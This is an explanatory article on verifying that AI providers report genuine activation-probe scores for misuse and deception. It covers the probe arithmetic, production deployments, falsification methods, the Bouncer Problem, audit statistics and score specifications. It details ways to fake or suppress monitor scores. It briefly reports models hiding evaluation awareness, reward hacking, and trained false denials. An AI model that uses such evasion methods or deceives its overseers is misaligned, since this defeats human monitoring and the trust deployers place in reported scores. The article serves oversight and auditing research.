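# How to check that an AI model provider reports genuine probe scores

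## What a reported probe score is and what the deployer cannot see

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the text gives help with a weapon or whether the model is being deceptive. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. By 2026, several AI companies were running probes on live traffic.

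Whoever runs the model can compute such a score with almost no extra work, but anyone else has to trust the score they are given. This becomes a problem when a deployer uses a model through a provider's interface and wants to act on the score, for instance by blocking a reply or sending a case to a human reviewer. The provider holds the model's weights (its learned parameters) and runs the model, so the deployer receives only a number, the reported score, and sees nothing of the computation behind it. The provider may have honest reasons to send the right number, but it may also have reasons to send a wrong one, such as saving money or looking good.

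### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations carry a lot of information about what the model is computing, but a person can't understand them by looking at the raw numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out.

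A linear probe reduces one such list to a single number:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer. The vector w, which has the same length, holds the weights that the probe's makers learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant offset. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1.

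Suppose that h has three entries instead of several thousand, that w = (2, −1, 0.5) and that b = −1. A token with activations (1.5, 0.5, 2.0) gives 3.0 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92. A short text of three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Activations h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.40 |

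The deployer usually wants one score for the whole text, so someone has to choose how to combine the token scores. Averaging the third column and then applying the sigmoid gives 0.61, while taking the highest token score gives 0.92. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a third rule, which uses the highest value reached by a moving average that starts at zero and gives the newest token a weight of one half. On these three tokens it gives about 0.75. If the system flags any text that scores above 0.65, it would flag this one under the second and third rules but not under the plain average. A provider could defend any of the three numbers as the probe's score, because they all come from the same activations and the same w and b.

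Real probes involve further choices, such as which layers to use and when to compute a score. Kramár and colleagues take activations from one layer near the middle of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations of all layers into one long vector, because their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. They also compute a score at every token while the model is writing, so a reply of 500 tokens has 500 scores.

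Calculating a probe score from a model's activations takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier model of modest size. But anyone who doesn't already have the activations must run the whole model to produce them.

### Who uses probes, and who gets to see the scores

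Anthropic has published the most detail. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which is a language model, and bases its decision on the sum of 0.55 times the probe's raw output and 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on production traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries.

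Anthropic has since applied the method to computer security. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 to detect cyber misuse as the model generates a response. The Claude Opus 5 system card, published with the model, describes the same two stages for cyber misuse, with a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier.

Google DeepMind's work runs along similar lines. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and they report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. In their combined system the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model settles the cases in between. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal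 monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. That system looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves. So do the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect in real time when a model is gaming the measure that decides its reward. (Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpreting model internals.)

Developers also read activations before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. Both were used in the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. This tool produces text rather than a score, so it is not a probe in the sense used here. But an outsider who reads the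 findings is in much the same position as a deployer who receives a reported score, because only the developer had the activations.

In the Anthropic and Google systems, the score goes to the next stage of the provider's own safeguards. The customer may notice a blocked reply but does not receive the score. Access to most widely deployed models is similarly limited, with interfaces that offer at best log-probabilities, which show how likely the model found each output token (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, *Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026). *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that access has been shrinking, because early interfaces returned log-probabilities and recent reasoning models often do not. Providers may have a security reason to withhold scores, because an attacker who received one with every request could see how close each attempt came to passing.

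Some smaller services built around open models have given customers access to internal signals. Since March 2024, Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, has let outsiders run text through a model and see which internal features respond. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presented a commercial service that let customers extract feature values. These features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, whose nonzero entries often match recognisable concepts. The market for these services seems to have been small. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

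A deployer who relies on reported scores today is probably working under a special contract, or with a company that hosts an open model and has agreed to attach a probe. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* distinguishes between providers that export their full internal signals, those that export a summary, and those that export only text. A probe score is a summary, so it can guide the deployer's decisions but does not contain enough information for the deployer to verify it independently.

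### Four claims inside the word "genuine"

A reported score is genuine if the named model processed the request, the activations came from that processing, the provider applied the agreed probe to them, and the provider reports the unaltered result for every request. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold, so a check that verifies one may not verify the others.

Researchers have studied the claim about the model more than the others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) note in *Model Equality Testing* that companies serving a model may quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save money), fine-tune it or add a watermark, possibly without telling users. A probe fitted to the original weights then receives activations from a somewhat different model. *Trust from afar*, a 2026 conference paper on testing remote models, observes that audits and safety evaluations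 all assume the provider is serving the model it claims to serve, and that access through an interface alone cannot confirm this.

The claim about the activations can be false even when the claim about the model is true, which is easy to overlook. A provider could answer the user with the right model but take the activations from somewhere else, such as an earlier request or a second run on a cleaned-up prompt. This could also happen by mistake, because servers process tokens from many customers' requests in one batch, and the software has to track which activations belong to which request.

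Some legitimate systems also take activations from another model by design. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal data in users' messages for the Japanese company Rakuten. The probes run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that works alongside the main one. That is fine for spotting an address or a phone number in a message. It would be a serious problem for a deception score, because a separate model's activations show how that model represents the text, not what the answering model was computing when it wrote it.

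The provider has applied the agreed probe only if it used the agreed layer, w and b, rule for combining tokens, and threshold, as set out in the worked example. A provider that uses a weighted sum like Anthropic's could report either the probe's own output or the blended score that decides whether to block, and the two can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The provider can also misreport the score. If the probe's score is 0.75 and the provider reports 0.60, a request that should be flagged at a threshold of 0.65 is not, and the deployer cannot tell from the reported score that it was changed. Missing scores are easier to catch, because the deployer can compare the number of requests it sent with the number of scores it received. Altered scores are hard to catch partly because flags are rare. On traffic like Anthropic's, where the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, a provider that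 always reported "not flagged" would agree with an honest provider on more than 94% of requests. Their reports would differ only on the flagged requests, which are the ones the deployer wanted the probe to find.

### Whether the probe works is a separate claim

None of this concerns the probe's validity, which is whether it detects what it is named for. A provider can run the right model, take the right activations, apply the agreed probe and report the result faithfully, and the score can still be wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. An honest provider using such a probe would report genuine scores that fail to flag attacks buried in long documents.

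A deployer that finds a missed attack has not shown that the provider faked the score, because a weak probe could have produced the same score. Every check on honesty therefore has to account for how the genuine probe behaves, including its errors. Proving that all the scores are genuine also does not show that they are useful.

### Three access situations

How much of this a deployer can check depends mostly on what it is able to hold in its own hands.

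| Situation | What the deployer can inspect | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights on someone else's servers | The model and the probe | Which weights the host ran on the request, and whether it sent the true result |
| Closed weights, published probe | w, b, the layer, the combining rule and the threshold | The model and its activations |
| Closed weights, closed probe | The reported score | Everything else |

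If the model's weights are open, the deployer or someone it hires can download the model, run the same text through it and compare scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of the Llama models, which many customers use through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The deployer can test all four claims this way, but it needs the hardware to run the model and has to allow for small numerical differences between machines. The difficulty is economic, because a deployer who recomputed every score would not need the host.

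When the provider publishes the probe but keeps the weights closed, the deployer knows the formula but lacks the activation vector h. It could ask the provider for the activation vectors and compute the scores itself. It could then check that the provider used the agreed probe, but not that the vectors are genuine, because it cannot recompute them without the weights.

The hardest case is when both the model's weights and the probe are closed. The large companies' production probes would fall into this category if those companies began to report scores, since their papers give the probes' formulas but not the learned weights. A deployer could not even tell whether the probe had changed since last month, unless the provider had committed to it in a way that would expose a change.

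### Hashes, commitments and how little direct work exists

A provider can use a cryptographic commitment to fix data, such as its probe weights, without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any size into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256), and nobody can in practice find two different inputs that produce the same string. The provider publishes the hash of the data combined with a random number, which prevents others from guessing the data. When the provider later reveals the data and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

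A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the provider committed to it, but not that the data was true at that moment. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to SAE feature values for each token before the verifier picks which tokens to examine. The paper states that the commitment does not prove that the provider computed those values on the request in question. The scheme relies on statistical tests and the cost of cheating, or on special hardware, to close that gap.

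Liu's paper is the closest published work on the problem of reported probe scores, but it is not a close match. Its experiments cover three open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Its "probes" are 96 reference prompts whose normal internal features the verifier knows in advance. The verifier uses them to detect whether a provider has swapped the model, not to detect deception or dangerous content. The results therefore bear on the claim about the model and, less firmly, on the claim about the activations.

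*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses secure hardware to produce a signed statement that a known, public safety filter ran before a response was sent. A hash ties the statement to that input and response. A deployer would want something close to this for a probe and its reported result. However, the filter is an ordinary program that processes input and output text, so the method doesn't need to show where activations came from. *Trust from afar* tests only the model's identity, on a benchmark built around GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

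No published experiment appears to measure how often a deployer notices when a dishonest provider misreports the scores of a deception or misuse probe. Most of the available measurements concern model identity, inference integrity or guardrail behaviour, and conclusions about probe scores can only be inferred from them.

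## How a provider can fake or degrade the scores

A dishonest provider can falsify a score by manipulating the model, the activations, the probe or the report itself, each in several ways. The table lists the main ones. Researchers have documented some of them for language models and automated explanations, but the table's claims about probe scores are based on argument rather than documented cases.

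| Falsification | Claim that fails | What the provider gains | What it costs the provider | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scores | Probe: none ran | Full control over the number of alarms | Almost nothing | Scores unrelated to the content, or different scores for the same text |
| Scores from a text classifier | Activations and probe | Believable scores without access to activations | Running the classifier | Scores that follow the wording and miss what only activations show |
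| Scores from a different model | Model, if it also wrote the reply; activations, if it supplied only the score | A cheaper model to run, if it also wrote the reply | Possibly worse replies, or a second model to run | Small shifts in replies or scores |
| Outdated or altered probe | Probe | No work on updates, or fewer alarms | Almost nothing | A lasting shift in scores, but none if the change came before the first report |
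| Alarms suppressed when costly | Report | Protection in the cases that matter most to the provider | Finding those cases, and the scandal if it comes out | Almost none, since all other scores are genuine |
| Rounded scores | Report | Cover for small errors and borderline cases | Nothing | Visible, but easy to excuse |
| Late or missing scores | Report | No alarm in time to block a reply | Nothing | Visible in timestamps and counts |

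The easiest way for a provider to fake scores is to invent them. A deployer could detect random numbers by sending the same text twice and getting two different scores, so a careful provider would make each number depend on the text and keep the share of alarms near the expected level. The scores would then look normal in aggregate, and only someone who knew what a particular text should score could tell that they were invented.

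Replacing the probe with a text classifier gives more believable scores, because the classifier responds to what the text is about. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that even a modest classifier needs far more computation than a probe, so the swap may not save money. It makes sense mainly for a provider whose servers don't expose activations, or whose classifier is tiny. It would damage a deception score most, because a classifier that sees only text can't tell a lie from an honest mistake in the same words.

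The large savings come from changing the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a system for proving that a provider ran the model it advertised, lists the usual shortcuts: a smaller or compressed model, skipped layers, a shortened context, or a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Some of these would spoil a probe score even if the provider didn't intend to. A server that returns a stored answer computes no activations for the new request, so any score attached to that answer can't be based on them. A server that shortens the context computes activations for only part of the text.

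Customers are unlikely to notice from the replies that a provider has compressed a model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four open models from that of the same models compressed to 8-bit numbers. The classifiers were about 49% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing text from entirely different models. These results are about text, so they don't show how much compression changes probe scores.

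Altering the probe takes even less effort, because changing one number, the offset b, can lower every score. In the worked example of the previous section, lowering b from −1 to −2 reduces the text's score under the moving-average rule from 0.75 to 0.58. This is below the threshold of 0.65, so the text no longer triggers the alarm.

Hiding only the most damaging alarms is probably the hardest falsification to detect. Suppose a probe flags 550 of 10,000 requests, and the provider hides the 50 alarms that would look worst in court. The alarm rate drops from 5.5% to 5.0%, and 99.5% of the scores are still genuine.

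Rounding scores weakens other checks. If the provider reports one decimal place, a genuine score of 0.61 and a compressed model's 0.64 both arrive as 0.6, so the deployer can't see the small difference that might have exposed the compression. A delayed score can't block a reply the user has already read. Software faults and busy servers can also cause delays and gaps in the scores, so neither proves bad faith.

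Billing for hidden reasoning closely parallels reporting probe scores. Providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and could make up their content or number. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes CoIn, a method that detects fabricated reasoning in up to 94.7% of cases but requires the provider's cooperation. The survey includes only one check on the served model that a customer can run alone. This is the model equality testing of Gao and colleagues, which compares text sampled from the service with text sampled from the original weights. With a closed model, the customer can only compare the service's output with its past output, which would reveal a change but not a substitution that was there from the start.

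### Why a provider would do it

Most research on dishonest providers assumes that they want to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a test for swapped models, describes its adversary as an economically rational provider that minimises serving costs while avoiding detection. This motive explains changes to the model better than it explains changes to the probe, which costs almost nothing to run once the model has run. The main expense comes from following up on alarms, for example with a second classifier or a human review, so a provider that pays for the follow-up saves money on every alarm it suppresses.

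Liability is a stronger motive for changing the score itself. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The bank has a reason to send the applicant an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant could use the true one to prove discrimination in court. Similarly, a high deception score is a written record that the provider's product may have misled someone, so the provider has a reason to lower it. Liability can also push scores up, because a provider that expects blame for missed attacks but not for false alarms gains by flagging too much.

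A provider may also fake or degrade scores to keep customers. A deployer who sees many alarms may conclude that the model is unsafe, or get tired of blocking harmless replies, and move to a competitor that has a less sensitive probe or reports its scores less honestly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that companies attend to fairness because of regulation and public image, both of which reward a company for appearing fair whether or not it is.

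At least one company has reportedly changed what outside checkers would see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This let it avoid both a regulatory crackdown and the cost of checking advertisers systematically. The case didn't involve probes, but the incentives are much the same, because Meta knew what the regulators would look at and could fix that for less money than fixing the whole problem would take.

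### The Bouncer Problem

The best-known theoretical result in this area concerns explanations. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) ask whether a user can trust the reasons a remote service gives for its decisions. They compare the service to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason.

In this setup, the provider holds a classifier C. The user sends an input x and receives a decision y = C(x), which is 0 or 1, together with an explanation. The input is split into x = (x_l, x_d), where x_l contains features that the provider may legitimately use and x_d contains features whose use it wants to hide, such as age or sex. An explanation has to work as a rule, so the stated decision must follow whenever the stated reason applies. The user can check that the reason is true of her and fits her decision, but not whether the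 provider applies the rule to anyone else.

To cheat, the provider first computes the real decision y using the hidden features. It then builds a surrogate, a different classifier C′ that uses only x_l and gives the same decision for this one input, C′(x_l) = y. Finally, it sends the user the real decision with an explanation of C′. It builds a new surrogate for each user.

A suitable surrogate always exists. In the extreme case, it refuses this one person and admits everybody else, but there are also many less contrived surrogates. Every legitimate classifier, meaning one that uses only x_l, can be paired with its opposite, which gives the reverse answer on every input. Exactly one classifier in each pair gives the decision y for this user, so half of all legitimate classifiers would serve the provider's purpose.

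The journal version, Le Merrer (2020), gives the example of a club that admits disguised people only if they are under 60. A disguised guest of 62 should hear that the club does not admit disguised people over 60. Instead, the provider deletes the age test from its decision tree, keeps the branch that this guest followed, and tells him that the club does not admit disguised people. This explanation is consistent with his refusal because he is disguised. But the provider tells a disguised guest of 49 that disguised people are welcome.

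This is why a user can't verify an explanation on its own. An honest provider whose real classifier was C′ would have sent the same decision and explanation, so the user can't tell from the message whether the provider is honest.

Several queries can reveal false explanations, because the two guests received rules that contradict each other. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs with the same legitimate features and different decisions. Such a pair exists if and only if the classifier's decisions depend on the hidden features, so a user who tried every possible input would detect that dependence. Finding a pair proves that the explanations were false, but nobody can try every input to a modern model, so a failed search is only weak evidence that they were true.

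### How many queries it takes to catch a contradiction

Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset to measure how rare these pairs are. The dataset describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and labels each client as a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 23 neurons, and the networks averaged about 77% accuracy. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status as the protected features. They then took 50 client profiles, replaced each client's protected features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the network's label changed.

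Swapping sex and marital status changed the label in 0.27% of cases, swapping age in 1.40%, employment in 1.86% and foreign status in 2.27%. Swapping all four at once changed it in 4.25%. When the label changes, the original and swapped inputs form an incoherent pair, so a user who tests n random pairs finds at least one incoherent pair with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate of label changes.

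The paper gives a range of 160 pairs (all four features) to 2,555 pairs (sex and marital status) for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. Its own rates give 107 and 1,704 pairs at 99%. These rates are averages, and they vary a lot between networks. The standard deviation for the four-feature swap was 3.13 percentage points, and a network one standard deviation below the mean would need about 409 pairs for 99% confidence.

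An organisation could manage these numbers, but a single loan applicant probably couldn't. A provider could also limit or ban users who send many near-identical requests. But the testers in this experiment picked pairs at random, and Le Merrer leaves open whether a smarter search would find contradictions faster. How often tests find contradictions also depends on how much the hidden features affect the decision. If a club admitted people by gender alone, every test with one man and one woman would expose it.

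The experiment involved no faked explanations. It measured only how often the networks' decisions would contradict an explanation that left out the protected features.

### What carries over to probe scores

The impossibility result for single answers also applies to probes, and the provider's task is even easier. Suppose a deployer knows the probe but not the model's weights. In the earlier example, the second token had activations (1.5, 0.5, 2.0) and a score of 0.92. A provider that wants to report 0.60 can change the first entry from 1.5 to 0.45. The formula then gives 0.9 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60. The false activation vector plays the same role as the surrogate classifier. The reported score follows from it exactly, so a deployer who repeats the arithmetic will find no error. With several thousand entries, the provider could spread the change across many of them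 so that no single entry looked odd.

Suppose the deployer has the true activations but not the probe. A linear probe on vectors of 4,000 entries has 4,001 adjustable numbers: the entries of w and the offset b. Unless the vectors happen to be affinely dependent, some probe will fit any 4,001 token scores the provider makes up, so the deployer could find a contradiction only with more scores than that.

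Looking for incoherent pairs mostly doesn't work for probe scores. "We do not admit disguised people" is a rule about everybody, so a disguised guest inside the club disproves it. But a score of 0.75 for one text implies nothing about the score of another. An honest provider may report quite different scores for two almost identical texts, because probes make errors and small changes of wording can change the activations. Le Merrer and Trédan restrict their detection method to explanations that act as logical rules.

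The deployer usually has only the reported score itself as evidence of whether it is genuine. A bouncer's decisions are easier to check, because people can see that a guest was turned away and compare the stated reason with what happened to other guests. The deployer does have other evidence if the provider blocks a reply but reports a low score for it, though a system that combines the probe with a second classifier could do this honestly.

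The deployer can still run some consistency tests. The same text should get the same score twice, apart from numerical noise. Most language models also process text from left to right, so the activations for the first 100 tokens don't depend on what comes later. If the deployer receives a score for every token, it can send a text and then a longer version with the same beginning, and the scores for the shared part should agree. These tests would catch random numbers and careless bookkeeping, but not a provider that consistently applies the wrong probe or uses a text classifier instead.

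### Later work on manipulated explanations and audits

Research since 2019 has mostly confirmed that outsiders are in a weak position. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for explanations that make an unfair model look fair, along with an algorithm that searches for them. The Bouncer attack invents a new surrogate for each person, whereas this algorithm can use one simple model to explain all the decisions, though it will not match some of them. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used four datasets about income, marketing, reoffending and credit to build explanations less than half as unfair as the model they described. These explanations still agreed with the model on more than 81% of decisions in the worst dataset and more than 96% in the best. Agreement was similar for people whose data had not been used to build the explanation, so a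 drop in agreement would not reveal the manipulation.

Deployers cannot solve the Bouncer Problem by pooling their probe scores. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data users would need to check a model's explanations by pooling them. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within some region around the user's input. Auditors can test the rule only if they have several inputs from the same region. With many features, these regions often become exponentially small, and the number of queries becomes impractical. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking such explanations requires an auditor with more access to the model. They also note that if the region shrinks to a single input, the rule is trivially accurate and useless as an explanation. A probe score is in effect a rule for a single input, so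 pooled scores give deployers no shared rule to test.

Audits of a model's decisions have a similar problem. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) shows that a company with a large-capacity model can always game an audit that uses only inputs and outputs, without losing much accuracy. It too recommends giving regulators deeper access.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied auditors who hold their own labelled examples. If the company knows which answers the auditor considers plausible, it can always pick answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor therefore has to keep the examples private, and even then they may not be enough. In simulated audits, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 examples stopped this completely in only one of four settings, an easy task of recognising smiles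 in photographs. In the other three, honest models made more mistakes and the auditor had to tolerate more disagreement, so companies could still hide some of the difference. By the same logic, a noisy probe would give a dishonest provider more room to fake scores than an accurate one.

How little a provider needs to falsify is clear from a calculation by Godinot and colleagues. An auditor sends 400 queries, half about each of two groups, and compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Each answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, so changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of 0.01. Suppose the auditor also knows the correct answers to k of the queries. If the provider alters m of n answers, the chance of catching it is

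P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a known-answer query. With q = 0.8, two altered answers in 400 and five known answers, P is only about 2%.

Their remedy is to make the provider answer a much larger set of queries, then let the auditor retrieve a random sample of the answers through a cryptographic method that hides which ones it picked. The provider can't tailor its false answers to the audited queries, so it has to spread them over the whole set. With 50 known answers, the calculated chance of detection rises from 68% to 90% for racial differences in a dataset on reoffending, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language differences in a dataset on hate speech. The improvement is partly due to the assumption that the provider erases the whole difference between the groups under the new protocol, but only half of it in the ordinary audit. A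 provider willing to risk failing more often could alter fewer answers. The result applies to probe scores only by analogy, since a deployer usually cares about individual alarms rather than average rates.

The most direct answer to the Bouncer Problem is cryptographic. Le Merrer and Trédan noted that nobody had yet adapted proofs of correct computation to explanations, and Yadav and colleagues did so in 2025. The model's owner commits to its weights in advance, then sends each customer an explanation with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the explanation came from those weights without revealing them. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. This prevents the owner from switching models between users, but the owner could still commit to weights chosen to mislead.

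Yadav and colleagues also have the owner commit to the explanation method's settings or publish them, because a dishonest owner could otherwise pick settings that make a decision look harmless. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) treats this freedom as the central problem. Many explanations fit the same decision and no single one is correct, so a provider can, without falsifying anything, choose one that nobody can contest. A provider has similar freedom with probe scores unless the parties have fixed how to calculate them, including how to combine token scores.

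## Agreeing what the score means and testing the probe first

A deployer can call a reported score wrong only if it and the provider have already agreed how the score should be computed. A score specification records that agreement. The specification is complete if an auditor with the weights could use it and a request's log to compute the score for any request, without asking the provider anything.

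| Item | What the specification should state | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A hash of the weights and configuration | An update changes the scores and nobody can prove it |
| Token sequence | Chat template, system prompt, hidden reasoning, any text added for the probe | The same visible text gets different scores |
| Number format | Precision of weights and activations, decimals in the reported score | A compressed model passes for the agreed one |
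| Layer | Which layer or layers, and the exact point in each | The probe reads vectors unlike those it learned from |
| Token positions | Prompt, reply or both, with or without reasoning | Irrelevant tokens dilute an average |
| Probe | w, b and any rescaling of the activations | A small change to b lowers every score |
| Aggregation | The rule that turns token scores into one score | One text has several defensible scores |
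| Threshold | Its value and the data and method that set it | The provider moves it to suit the alarm count |
| Tolerance | The largest difference that counts as numerical noise | Honest scores fail a check, or false ones pass |

A small omission from the probe's description can change the score. For example, the probe in Shire and Kim (2026), *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, first rescales each activation by the mean and standard deviation of the activations on its training prompts, so somebody who had only w and b would compute the wrong score.

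The threshold caused a larger problem in the best-known work on deception probes. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive, and reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could match that figure only by using the released code's threshold, which was set differently from the paper's written method. The written method averages the token scores within each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code pooled the token scores of all the responses and took the 99th percentile. With the threshold set as the paper described, detection on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%. If a provider followed the written method and an auditor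 followed the code, they would disagree about many alarms, even with identical activations.

The two sides also have to agree what counts as one alarm. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that false alarms add up when the probe has several chances to raise one during a task. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has about a 40% chance of at least one. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise a 5% false alarm rate while the deployer's staff review about 40% of harmless tasks.

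### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

The visible conversation is usually only part of what the model processes. The provider may put a system prompt (standing instructions) ahead of the user's message, and before answering, a reasoning model writes text that the user never sees. Each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so this hidden text changes the score of the visible reply. The same question can get two different genuine scores if the provider edits the system prompt between runs.

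Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. Under that prompt, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the system prompt described a free-tier user, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The probe may have been right both times, because under the free-tier prompt the model behaved like the original model and perhaps had no hidden goal to deny. But a deployer who saw only the denials and their scores could not tell whether a system prompt or a dishonest provider had caused the difference.

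The chat template, which assembles a conversation into one token sequence, determines whether earlier reasoning stays in the text. By default, the templates of the open models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 delete it, while Kimi K3's keeps it. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, where a hint had pushed the model away from the answer it believed, keeping the reasoning improved detection on both model families where they tried it.

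The method also needs text that neither the user nor the model wrote. After the reply, the software adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fills in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and takes the difference between the two probe scores. An auditor can't reproduce that difference without the exact question and answers.

Updates can change the hidden text too. Llama 3.1's chat template adds a default system message that Llama 3's lacked. After that update, Shire and Kim's probe flagged harmless prompts from one test set about five times as often as before. Shire and Kim could not tell how much of the increase came from the new message and how much from the new weights.

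A provider may have commercial reasons to keep its system prompt and the model's reasoning secret. It can still log the exact token sequence of each request and show the log only to an auditor, or publish a hash of the log and reveal the contents if a dispute arises. The deployer should at least be told how many hidden tokens each request contained and when the system prompt changes.

### Who builds the probe

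Large providers build probes in-house. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI trained probes for harassment, violence and wrong answers on a version of ChatGPT-4o, which nobody outside the company can run. If a provider keeps such a probe secret, the deployer can check only whether the scores are accurate on examples it labelled. It can't tell what data the provider used to train the probe, or even whether a probe exists. But secrecy also prevents attackers from studying the probe and avoids revealing anything about the model's internals.

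If a provider publishes the probe, its training data and its code, outsiders can look for mistakes. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold discrepancy because the code was public. If the model is closed, outsiders could not retrain the probe, but they could still look for shortcuts in the training data, such as deceptive examples that are all longer than the honest ones. Publication also helps attackers, though probably less than the reported scores do, because w alone is of limited use to someone who can't compute a trial text's activations.

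An outside auditor can also build the probe under supervision. The auditor brings labelled examples and training code. The provider runs the model on its own machines and lets the auditor fit the probe to the resulting activations. The auditor then knows the training data, the test results and the final w and b. But the provider sees the auditor's examples, and the auditor sees the activations unless the training code runs in a closed environment that releases only the finished probe. The auditor also has to return whenever the model changes, and the deployer still needs evidence that the provider serves the same model to customers.

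A supervised outside build gives the deployer the best evidence. If the provider refuses, a published probe is the next best choice.

### What disclosed activations give away

Activations can reveal text and model weights, depending on who receives them. These risks are inferred from how language models compute rather than from a documented attack on a probe service.

Anyone with the model's weights can recover the text behind a series of activation vectors one token at a time, by running the model on every possible next token and keeping the one whose activations match. A recipient without the weights can't do this, but could train a decoder from enough pairs of texts and vectors. Researchers already train language models, called "Activation Oracles", to answer plain-language questions about an activation vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly,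 Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested them, but their answers were not reliable for the property the paper studied.

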